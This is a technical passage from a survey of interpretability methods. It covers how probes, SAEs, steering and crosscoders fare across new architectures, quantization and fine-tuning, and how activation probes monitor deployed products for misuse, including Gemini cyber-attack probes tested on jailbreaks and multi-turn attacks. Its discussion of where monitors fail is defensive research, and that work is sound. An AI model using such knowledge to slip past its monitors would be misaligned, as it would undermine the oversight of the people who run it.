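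A model can need more than two streams even when the effective number is two. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the three largest weights for each token, perplexity rose by less than 3 percent. With two, it rose by 12 to 14 percent, and when the restriction applied to writing, the score on a set of grade-school maths problems fell from 96 to 58 percent. The Qwen Team saw a similar effect in training, where restricting each layer to two streams seemed to do little harm at first but hurt the model later. A tool that reads only the most heavily used streams could miss something the model needs for arithmetic.

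The results on mixing are more encouraging. Replacing the mixers in layers 22 to 42 with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9 percent and left the average score on six benchmarks almost unchanged (84.26 percent, compared with 84.22), so each stream in the second half of the model is close to an ordinary residual stream. The same change in the first half raised perplexity by 41 percent. But fixing each early mixer at its average raised perplexity by 0.2 percent, so the early mixers hardly need to vary between tokens. An analyst tracing influence through these layers could probably use the same mixing weights for every prompt, which would remove one source of variation between attribution graphs.

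### Layers that choose among earlier layers

In a standard transformer, layer 30 receives the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. It has no way to pick out what layer 3 contributed, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind Kimi, let each layer weight the earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as

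$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \text{softmax}_i\big(q_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_i)\big)$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_l$ is a vector that layer $l$ learns in training and uses for every token. The weights still differ between tokens because the $v_i$ differ. Designers can initialize $q_l$ to zero, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes, so that every layer begins training with a plain average of the earlier $v_i$.

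Moonshot built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, on this design, according to the model card (*Kimi K3*). The company released the weights on 27 July 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the same design.

Keeping every earlier output takes memory. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, so a version that kept every output would store 187 vectors of 7,168 numbers, or 1.3 million numbers, for each token. Developers can reduce this by summing outputs in blocks. AliceAI's model uses blocks of eight. With the same block size, a model as deep as Kimi K3 would store at most 25 vectors per token.

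The layers no longer all share a single stream. A probe or SAE can still work on $a_l$, an ordinary vector of width $d$, but $a_l$ is a mixture made for layer $l$, and the next layer may use a very different one. A concept that is strong in $a_{20}$ and missing from $a_{21}$ may still be available later, since layer 40 can retrieve it from the stored outputs. A failed probe at one layer is therefore even weaker evidence that the model lacks a concept than it would be in a standard transformer.

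Direct logit attribution measures a layer's contribution to the logits by multiplying the layer's output $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The method relies on the plain sum of layer outputs, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If the model also takes a weighted sum before its final step, layer $i$ contributes $\alpha_i W_U v_i$, apart from normalisation. The researcher has to record the weights $\alpha_i$, and the result holds only while they stay fixed.

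Patching an output can change these weights. Suppose three earlier outputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a patch to the second output raises its score to 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first output now counts for less, although the patch didn't change it. As with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, repeating the patch with the weights held at their original values separates the effect of the patched output from the effect of the changed weights.

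In return, the weights show which layers use which earlier results, information a standard transformer doesn't provide. The block version is less precise, because a weight on a block of eight outputs doesn't show which of them mattered. These points follow from the equations and still need testing on a model like Kimi K3.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer applies one group of layers several times, so that it can compute for longer without having more parameters. If $G$ stands for the whole group, the model computes

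$$x^{(r+1)} = G\big(x^{(r)}\big)$$

Looping goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes the best-developed recent example, Ouro, a family of language models. Its developers took it through pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it used parameters two to three times as efficiently as ordinary models. The model cards for Kimi K3 and Hy4 mention no loops. One likely reason is that looping saves parameters but not computation, since four layers run six times take about as much computation as 24 layers run once. Kimi K3 does the opposite, using only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

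The assumption of a fixed sequence of layers fails here. In the looped model with four layers and six rounds, "layer 2" refers to six different moments in the computation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls each moment a virtual layer. Someone using SAEs has to decide whether to train 4 dictionaries on activations pooled across the rounds or 24 separate ones.

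The same analysis gives some reason to hope that fewer dictionaries or probes will be enough. Many looped models settle into a cycle in which a given layer produces nearly the same activation and attention pattern in each further round. Once that happens, a dictionary or probe trained on one late round should also work on the next. The early rounds, before the model has settled, are harder. Each round also repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through once over its full depth, so a lens might show an answer forming several times.

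The cycle complicates steering. Suppose each round halves any disturbance to the settled activation. A vector added once then shrinks to about 6 percent of its strength after four rounds, because $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$. A vector added in every round builds up to twice its strength instead:

$$v\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 2v$$

A hook attached to the physical layer adds the vector every time that layer runs, which may not be intended. Switching off a neuron is ambiguous in the same way, because setting its weights to zero removes it from all six rounds, whereas a hook can remove it from one.

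*From Growing to Looping* (2026) tested how well such models tolerate changes. In the four-layer, six-round model, attention's contribution to the residual stream rose and fell in a four-layer cycle. Swapping a single layer hurt this model's performance considerably more than that of the other models tested, including one with separate layers before and after the loop. Large effects from patching or removal in a fully looped model may therefore reflect general fragility, so experimenters need to compare them with the effects of unrelated changes of similar size.

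Some looped models also learn when to stop, a feature that *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) examines. Such a model might use two rounds for an easy token and six for a hard one, so the last round is not a fixed place for a probe. A lens can be easier to apply if training has prepared the model to answer after any round, because the activation at the end of each round is then already in the format that the output step uses.

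### Reasoning without words

Models with latent reasoning also do extra computation, but they do it between the prompt and the answer. Where an ordinary reasoning model would write out its steps, a latent one passes its final activation back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

$$h_t = F\big(E(x),\, e_1, \dots, e_t\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

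$E(x)$ is the embedded prompt, $F$ is the transformer, and $g$ either leaves the vector as it is or applies a learned change. After a set number of steps, the model goes back to writing text. It chooses no token during those steps, so the limit of about 17 bits per step on written reasoning does not apply.

Researchers commonly use two methods to train models that reason in vectors instead of text. Coconut starts from written reasoning and gradually replaces pieces of it with vectors. CODI trains a latent model to give the right answer and to match the activations of a model that writes out its steps. The models studied so far are small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. The open flagship models have not switched to latent reasoning: Kimi K3 returns its reasoning as text, and Hy4 reasons in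 words by default.

The logit lens can sometimes recover reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), latent vectors encode the reasoning steps on a set of grade-school maths problems, and projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary makes those steps visible. This may work because both training methods begin from written reasoning. A model that learned latent reasoning without written examples might be less likely to represent its steps in a form that matches words.

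The vectors may also hold something that no single sentence could. One theoretical proposal is that Coconut searches several paths at once. If a puzzle leads from A to both B and C, the first latent vector would be the average of their embeddings:

$$e_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_B + e_C)$$

A lens would then show B and C at equal strength, and someone who looked only at the top word would miss half the search. An earlier case study seemed to find such a search in Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, where the probabilities of different next steps looked like the branches of a tree.

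But *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that Coconut solves those puzzles without any reasoning tokens, and argues that the case study would have found the same if it had made the model answer immediately instead of letting it continue in words. The paper also cites concurrent work that found a real parallel search in models trained on latent reasoning from scratch, but not in models fine-tuned to use it. A model can therefore show the same readable pattern without using it to compute the answer.

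The remedy is to intervene on the latent vectors, as with any other activation. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares latent vectors with the representations of written steps, then changes the vectors to see whether the answer changes as predicted. A full circuit is harder to obtain because each latent step is another pass through the whole model. With 16 layers and six latent steps, the longest path from the prompt to the first word of the answer runs through $7 \times 16 = 112$ layers.

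### Writing a whole passage at once

A diffusion language model starts with a passage in which some or all positions contain a mask, a placeholder for a missing token. At each step $s$ it estimates the missing tokens from everything that is already there, before or after the gap:

$$p\big(x_i \mid x^{(s)}\big) \quad \text{for every masked position } i$$

The software fills in some of these tokens, and the model runs again on the fuller passage. DeepSeek V4, Hy4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3 generate text from left to right instead.

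The tools are harder to apply because each newly filled position can change the activations at all the others, which doesn't happen in an ordinary transformer. A passage of 256 tokens written in 64 steps produces 16,384 activations at each layer (64 per token) instead of 256.

The activations also differ between filled positions, where the input contains the token itself, and masked positions, where the input is always the same placeholder. Activations at masked positions can therefore differ from one another only because of their position and the surrounding text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains one SAE on masked positions and another on filled ones. Its quick tests use 1 million tokens, or about 490 passages of 2,048 tokens each. That is useful for comparing training settings, but it is very little data compared with the billions of tokens Goodfire used. Because each layer has two SAEs, researchers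 must also work out whether a feature for French, for example, at masked positions corresponds to one at filled positions.

A probe needs a rule for choosing the step as well as the layer. A probe trained on half-complete passages might fail on nearly empty ones, so its training data should cover the whole process. A lens still decodes words, but they are candidates for the current position rather than the next one. Patching loses a convenient check, because a change at "Dallas" can now affect earlier tokens. An attribution graph would explain one position at one step. Monitoring may benefit, because a monitor could check a rough version of the entire answer before anyone sees the first word, whereas a monitor on an ordinary model receives the beginning first and has to pass or block it.

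### Models designed to be readable

All these designs are meant to make models better or cheaper, and their effect on interpretability is incidental. Some researchers instead build models to be easier to understand. Barez and colleagues list several such approaches, including training with sparse features, sparse attention or sparse weights.

Weight-sparse training forces most of a model's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher tracing a behaviour has few paths to follow. She also studies the model itself instead of an approximation such as a transcoder. But the weights also store what the model has learned. Keeping one weight in a hundred would reduce a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from 16.8 million weights to 168,000, and a model made of such matrices would almost certainly be much less capable.

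Making the model wider could restore the number of non-zero weights, but to have 16.8 million again, the matrix would have to be ten times larger in each direction, with 1.68 billion entries, and the activations would be ten times as long. GPUs are fastest on dense blocks of numbers. Unless the software can skip the zeros efficiently, each use of the matrix would take 100 times as much computation as the dense original. This rough calculation shows why a developer who trains at the limit of the available hardware would hesitate to widen the model.

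Making only part of the model sparse is a compromise that takes fewer resources. *Beyond Dense States* (2026) does this for latent reasoning by routing each step through a sparse transcoder. Each step then consists of a limited number of features that researchers can label and test, rather than a vector in which every number is active. The computation between steps remains just as hard to interpret.

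Designs that make models easier to read have trouble spreading because of the criteria developers use. The Qwen Team judged every proposed change by its effect on loss and benchmark scores, the resources it required in training and use, and the stability of training. Readability was not a criterion, so a design that made a model easier to read but slightly slower would have been rejected. Readability could still decide between designs that are otherwise equally good. The Qwen Team dropped the mixer between streams because moving data is the main bottleneck in generating text, and the resulting design happens to be easier to trace.

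## What has to be redone when a model is updated, fine-tuned or compressed?

A new architecture is the biggest change for a probe or SAE, but smaller changes are far more common. For example, a server starts to process more requests at once, someone compresses the weights to save memory, or the developer fine-tunes the model. Existing probes and SAEs still run and return numbers after such a change, so a team may not notice that the numbers have become wrong.

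For a linear probe, the effect of any such change comes down to one term. If the activation for a given text shifts from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

If a probe's threshold is zero and a change to the model lowers its scores by 1, a text that scored 4 is still classified the same way, but a text that scored 0.5 is not. A probe has one threshold, whereas an SAE has one for each of its thousands of features, so small shifts will probably disturb an SAE more. A steering vector has no threshold and keeps working as long as later layers respond to its direction in the same way.

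### The same weights on a different server

Activations can change even if the weights do not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. On a GPU, the order depends partly on batch size, the number of texts processed together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations when the server is busy.

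Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how this affects probes. He trained 768 probes to recognise spam or positive film reviews from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. He trained each probe in one configuration and tested it in others, varying the batch size (4, 8 or 16) and the number format (32-bit, float16 or bfloat16). Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps fewer digits and covers a wider range.

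When the probes read the last token of the prompt, their accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Khatri also compared verdicts example by example and found that 0.076 percent of them changed. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts.

Probes that read the model's answer were less stable, mainly because the answer changed. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the text continues differently from there. With bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of the prompts, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed for 25 percent. Across all configurations, 2.76 percent of the probes' verdicts at the twentieth token changed. The rate was 12.9 percent where the text had diverged and 0.15 percent where it had not.

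A team can get a reproducible verdict on a finished answer by running the text through the model again in one fixed configuration. Making the answer itself reproducible requires server software whose rounding does not depend on how requests are batched.

Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 points, because 6,671 verdicts changed from negative to positive and 6,813 changed the other way. A company that suspends accounts based on single verdicts should therefore count changed verdicts as well as errors.

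Spam and film reviews are easy to classify, so most examples are far from the threshold. A monitor for rare misuse may have much narrower margins, and busy servers use larger batches than 16. Khatri also had to discard one configuration because Gemma-3-4B produces activations larger than float16 can represent, and 80 percent of the stored vectors contained no valid numbers.

He did not test SAEs or steering vectors. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved an activation by about 1 percent of its length. The steering vectors that Anthropic subtracted from Mythos Preview were about ten times as large as that shift, relative to the model's typical activation, so rounding should have little effect on that steering. Rounding could still switch SAE features on or off if they are close to their cut-off.

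### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The simplest method divides the weights by a step size $s$, rounds them to whole numbers and multiplies by $s$ again:

$$\hat{W} = s \cdot \text{round}(W / s), \qquad s = \frac{\max |W|}{2^{b-1} - 1}$$

If the largest weight in a group is 1.27, the step is 0.01 at $b = 8$ bits, and a weight of 0.304 becomes 0.30. At 4 bits the step is about 0.18, and the same weight becomes 0.36.

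Steering tolerates quantization well. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At each precision, they computed new steering vectors as differences of means from the same pairs of texts, instead of reusing the 16-bit vectors. Cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors (1 means the same direction) was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits.

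Even the lowest of these values, a cosine of 0.945, suggests that an old vector would mostly still work. About 95 percent of its length lies along the new direction, but a perpendicular component of about 33 percent of its length ($\sqrt{1 - 0.945^2}$) could have other effects. Recomputing the vector takes little work, so there is no good reason to reuse the old one.

Steering usually reduces a model's ability, so Bhandari and Wade compared maths scores at steering strengths that changed the text's sentiment equally. Steering lowered scores by about as much at 8 bits as at 16 bits. The drop was 1 percentage point smaller at 8 bits, with a 90 percent interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. The results at 4 bits were inconclusive. Compression did far more damage than steering to one model, Mistral, whose maths score fell from 54.5 to 36.5 percent at 4 bits without steering.

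The test they first chose would have missed the drop in performance caused by steering. They added the vector only at the last token, so it acted just once on a multiple-choice question, which the model answers in one step. Scores stayed flat however strong the vector was. The maths problems required written solutions, so the vector acted at every step. Before repeating a test after a change, a team should check that the intervention can affect the test's results.

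SAEs are more fragile than steering vectors. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept the original SAEs and ran the same text through full-precision and rounded versions of two small models. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two versions correlated above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity change, Pythia-70M | Perplexity change, Gemma-2-2B |
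|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +1.0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | +2.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +14.7% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +71.2% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +371.1% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly all the features that failed the test still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so they had become less reliable but had not disappeared. Features with high peak activations were the most likely to survive. In Gemma, 92 percent of the quarter of features with the highest peaks survived at 6 bits, compared with 5 percent of the quarter with the lowest. A team can therefore guess from the original model which features are at risk.

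Duan's results for Pythia show features degrading while perplexity barely moves. They are more convincing than the Gemma result Duan emphasises, in which perplexity improved at 7 bits while almost a fifth of the features degraded. Gemma's perplexity was 459 before any rounding, compared with about 68 for Pythia, which has a thirtieth of the parameters. The two models divide text into tokens differently, but the larger model would normally have the lower perplexity, so a gap this large suggests a problem with how Gemma was run.

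The 4-bit figures probably overstate the damage in practice, because commercial methods round more carefully than the one used in the study. The study also left out features active on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tokens, which could include many that matter for safety, such as a feature for a rare kind of fraud.

Pruning, another form of compression, sets some weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on the original models did nearly as well on the pruned models as SAEs trained from scratch on the pruned models. Duan removed only 16 percent of Gemma's weights, yet 61 percent of the features failed his test.

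Different pruning methods may partly explain the gap, but the two studies also measured different things. Gupte and colleagues mainly looked at how well the dictionary worked as a whole, including how accurately it rebuilt activations. Duan checked whether each feature was still active on the same tokens. A dictionary can rebuild an activation well using a somewhat different set of features. Its reconstruction error then stays low, but the old labels become less reliable.

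### After a fine-tune

The same difference between the whole dictionary and its individual features appears after fine-tuning, which changes the weights deliberately. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and read them with SAEs trained on the original model. He compared activations before and after on the same texts, first directly and then as lists of feature strengths. The table shows average cosine similarities at the end of training:

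| Task | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.96 means a difference of about 28 percent of that length, far more than the 1 percent from rounding. The SAE's cut-offs magnify the change. If a feature needs a reading of 1 to become active, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 makes it inactive. The low values show that a feature-based alarm on a late layer needs testing again, even after training on only 2,000 examples. They do not prove that fine-tuning rewrote those particular features, because random noise of the same size would also push many features across their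 cut-offs.

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model through much more extensive fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the base model often remain useful in the chat model. *DLM-Scope* reports that SAEs trained on the base version of the diffusion model Dream-7B worked almost as well in the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself, except at the deepest layer. Chopra also found the largest changes in late layers.

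*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that features from SAEs trained on the base models still steered the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, so this is also evidence that SAE-based steering works on models with linear attention. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a commercial example, in which researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to read conversations with further-trained versions.

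These results fit with Chopra's if fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate. Steering along a feature's direction can then still have the expected effect, even if the feature's activation has become a less reliable signal. Ordinary steering vectors may keep working for the same reason, though a team should still repeat the strength test. A more basic limitation of a base model's SAE is that it may have no feature for something the fine-tune introduced, because it was trained before the fine-tune.

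### Finding what a fine-tune changed

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find such additions. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope the differences are few enough to examine. A common tool is the crosscoder, applied in the previous section to parallel residual streams. Here it learns a single dictionary for two models.

The researcher runs the base model $A$ and the chat model $B$ on the same text and records both activations at the same layer. As with the streams, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths $z$ and rebuilds each activation separately, so each feature $j$ has two output vectors, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$:

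$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

In its original form, training minimises both errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \big( \lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert \big)$$

If a feature matters only to the chat model, its vector for the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

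$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^B \rVert - \lVert d_j^A \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^A \rVert, \lVert d_j^B \rVert\big)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its base and chat vectors are equally long, 1 if it has no base vector, and 0 if it has no chat vector. Features that score above 0.9 are candidates for what fine-tuning added.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many such candidates are false, for two reasons that both follow from the penalty.

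The first cause is that the penalty can erase a weak vector. For example, a feature with strength 1 might contribute a vector of length 0.3 to the base model and 1 to the chat model, with $\lambda = 0.8$. If the learned base vector has length $a$, its share of the loss is $(0.3 - a)^2 + 0.8a$, which is smallest at $a = 0$. For the chat model, the loss is smallest at a length of 0.6. The feature therefore scores 1 and looks new, although the base model also has it.

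The other cause is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature with two vectors of length 1 adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. Separate dictionary entries for the base model and the chat model, each with a vector of length 1, also add 2. If the dictionary has separate entries, the chat model's entry looks specific to that model, although both models represent the same concept.

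To detect false candidates, Minder and colleagues test how well the feature's chat vector explains the base model's activations. They find the best multiplier over many tokens $t$:

$$\beta_j^A = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \big\lVert \beta\, z_j(t)\, d_j^B - x^A(t) \big\rVert^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^B$ for the chat model in the same way and divide the first value by this one. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's errors identifies features that the penalty erased, and repeating it on the rebuilt activations identifies concepts that the dictionary split in two.

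Changing the training method also helps. BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch. Places are limited, so training favours one shared entry over two separate ones, which would take up two places. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features found with the original method failed the checks, while most of the candidates found with BatchTopK passed.

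The remaining candidates often responded to specific kinds of input. For example, one feature responded strongly to a user's dislike of French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb, which suggests that the model handles different kinds of objectionable requests separately. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

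Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affected the output. They added the features' chat vectors to the base model's activation, let the chat model finish the computation and compared its predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. On tokens 2 to 10 of the answer, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK candidates closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models, and the other half closed 6 percent.

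Over whole answers, even the full dictionary closed only 59 percent of the gap, and the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more. So an important change may be missing from the candidates. The method also cannot show whether the chat model learned a new concept or started using an old one in new situations. A crosscoder is therefore better for generating hypotheses about what a fine-tune changed than for certifying that it changed nothing else.

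### A new training run or a larger sibling

If a developer retrains the same design from different random starting values, the old tools should fail completely, because the two models' coordinates are unrelated. Two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so the old probe's output would be little more than noise. Comparing the old and new models' activations on a few hundred texts is therefore a quick way to identify what kind of update a release is. It is probably a fine-tune if the activations still resemble the old ones, as they did in Chopra's experiment, and probably a new training run if almost no resemblance remains after subtracting the average activation.

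The two models may still represent many of the same features in different coordinates. Model stitching tries to learn the translation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used it on pairs of different sizes from the same family. For a small model $A$ and a larger model $B$, they learned a linear map with an offset in each direction:

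$$T_{\uparrow}(x_A) = P_{\uparrow} x_A + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad T_{\downarrow}(x_B) = P_{\downarrow} x_B + b_{\downarrow}$$

Training needs only the two models' activations on the same text, without labels. It minimises the translation errors and also the errors after a round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert T_{\uparrow}(x_A) - x_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_{\downarrow}(x_B) - x_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \big( \lVert T_{\downarrow}T_{\uparrow}(x_A) - x_A \rVert^2 + \lVert T_{\uparrow}T_{\downarrow}(x_B) - x_B \rVert^2 \big)$$

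To test a map, the researchers started a computation in the small model, translated the activation and finished in the large model. From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, the loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's own loss of 3.07. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the loss was 3.28, well above the small model's own 2.52. From Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B, the loss was much lower, at 2.73.

With these maps, one can transfer each kind of tool. To use an old probe, the researcher translates the new model's activation down and applies the probe there. A steering vector $v$ becomes $P_{\uparrow} v$, and its strength has to be set again. For an SAE, the maps merge with its weights:

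$$W'_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}} P_{\downarrow}, \qquad W'_{\text{out}} = P_{\uparrow} W_{\text{out}}$$

Probes transferred best between models. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's raw activations was about as accurate on Pythia-160M, without retraining, as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself.

Steering gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma answer in another European language. Some worked nearly as well as vectors computed on the target model, while others hardly worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to do better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

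SAEs did not transfer well enough to use directly, partly because the larger model's residual stream has more dimensions. Pythia-70M's has 512 and Pythia-160M's has 768, so a transferred SAE can cover at most two thirds of the larger space. In the Gemma pair, the transferred SAE left up to 42 percent of the variance unexplained. But transferred SAEs were a good starting point for further training. An SAE initialized with the transferred weights needed 30 to 50 percent less computation than a randomly initialized one to explain about 90 percent of the variance in Pythia-160M, including the computation for the map.

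The models in each pair came from the same family, used the same tokenizer and were trained on the same data. Two training runs of the same design should be at least as easy to stitch, though Chen and colleagues tested only models of different sizes. A successor with new training data, a different tokenizer or a different kind of attention is a harder case. Chen and colleagues also trained the maps on ordinary web text rather than conversations, so a probe transferred for use on chat needs to be tested there, even between models of the same family.

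### One team, three changes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team has a probe for fraud requests and an SAE on the middle layer of an open-weight model. The team relies on 50 labelled SAE features. It also held out 2,000 harmless and 500 fraudulent conversations from training and stored the probe's old score for each one.

The team first moves to 8-bit serving, reruns all 2,500 conversations and compares the verdicts one by one. The probe flagged 20 harmless conversations before the move and now flags 34, with 17 new flags and three old ones gone. If changes in both directions were equally likely, at least 17 of the 20 changes would be new flags only about 0.1 percent of the time, so the scores have probably drifted upwards. If the fraudulent conversations still score well above the harmless ones, the team needs only a new threshold, which it should set on separate data. The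 team also correlates each of its 50 features before and after the move. At the rate Duan measured for Gemma at 8 bits, it would expect to lose none or one.

Next, the developer releases a fine-tuned version. The team repeats the comparison and also trains a second probe on the new activations. If the new probe does clearly better on the test conversations, it replaces the old one. The team can keep the SAE if it still reconstructs the activations well and its 50 features still respond to the right passages. The fine-tune may also have introduced behaviour that neither tool covers, so the team trains a crosscoder on the two versions and checks the candidates.

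The successor has hybrid attention and comes from a new training run. Probes and SAEs should still suit its residual stream (see the earlier section on hybrids), but the old probe and SAE weights no longer match its coordinates. The team first checks its hooks and picks a layer again, because layer 20 may now have a different function. It then trains a new probe on the old conversations. For the SAE, it can compare a stitched initialization with a random one in a short trial. If the tokenizer has changed, the team has to match activations at points in the text where a token ends in both models.

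| Change | Measure again | Retrain | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit serving | Verdict changes, false alarms, the 50 features, steering strength | Usually only the threshold; recompute steering vectors | Probe, SAE, all data |
| Fine-tune | The same, plus reconstruction error and feature labels | The probe if a new one does better; late-layer SAEs if needed; a new crosscoder | Often the middle-layer SAE, all data |
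| Hybrid successor from a new run | Everything, including hooks and choice of layer | Probe, steering vectors and SAE | Conversations, most labels, test procedure |

### Do labelled data outlast the tools?

In this example, the team keeps its conversations through all three changes and replaces nearly everything else. Published experiments mostly support this approach. Bhandari and Wade used the same pairs of texts to compute new steering vectors at each precision. In the tests on recurrent models described earlier, the usual difference-of-means method worked on both Mamba and a transformer.

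Data do not always outlast tools, however. A base model's SAE can remain useful through extensive fine-tuning, and stitching can move a probe to a related model without any labels. Labels can also go out of date if they describe a particular model, such as "the model knows the answer" or "the model has noticed that this is a test". A successor may know answers that the old model did not, or recognise a test that the old model took for a real conversation. Labels that describe only the text, such as "this message asks for help with fraud", remain correct for any model.

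Recorded answers can also become outdated when a model changes. Even a change of batch size can alter what a model writes, and a fine-tune will alter it more. The old answers remain valid examples of fraud or honesty, but a probe that does well on them may do worse on the new model's answers. Test sets can also leak into training data, and a good result may then only mean that the model was trained on the examples.

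The team should therefore store the prompt with every recorded answer and note whether each label describes the text or the model. After an update, it can keep the labels that describe the text, generate new answers from the prompts, and recheck the labels that describe the model.

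## Can readings of internal activations monitor a product?

The team with the fraud probe was a made-up example, but Google, Anthropic and the Japanese internet company Rakuten use probes to monitor real products. Probes are attractive for this because the model computes its activations anyway, so checking them adds almost no computation. It is much harder to keep the alarms reliable when users write things that nobody anticipated in training.

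### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a monitor. Its probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. A second language model could check every request instead, but one of comparable ability might double the cost of the service. Cyber misuse is a difficult test case because an attacker and an engineer fixing a program may ask nearly the same question about its weaknesses.

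The training set had 3,175 examples, including only 41 multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts harmlessly and becomes explicit over several messages. The test covered more kinds of prompt than the training:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
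| Ordinary long requests | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks that a language model has rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

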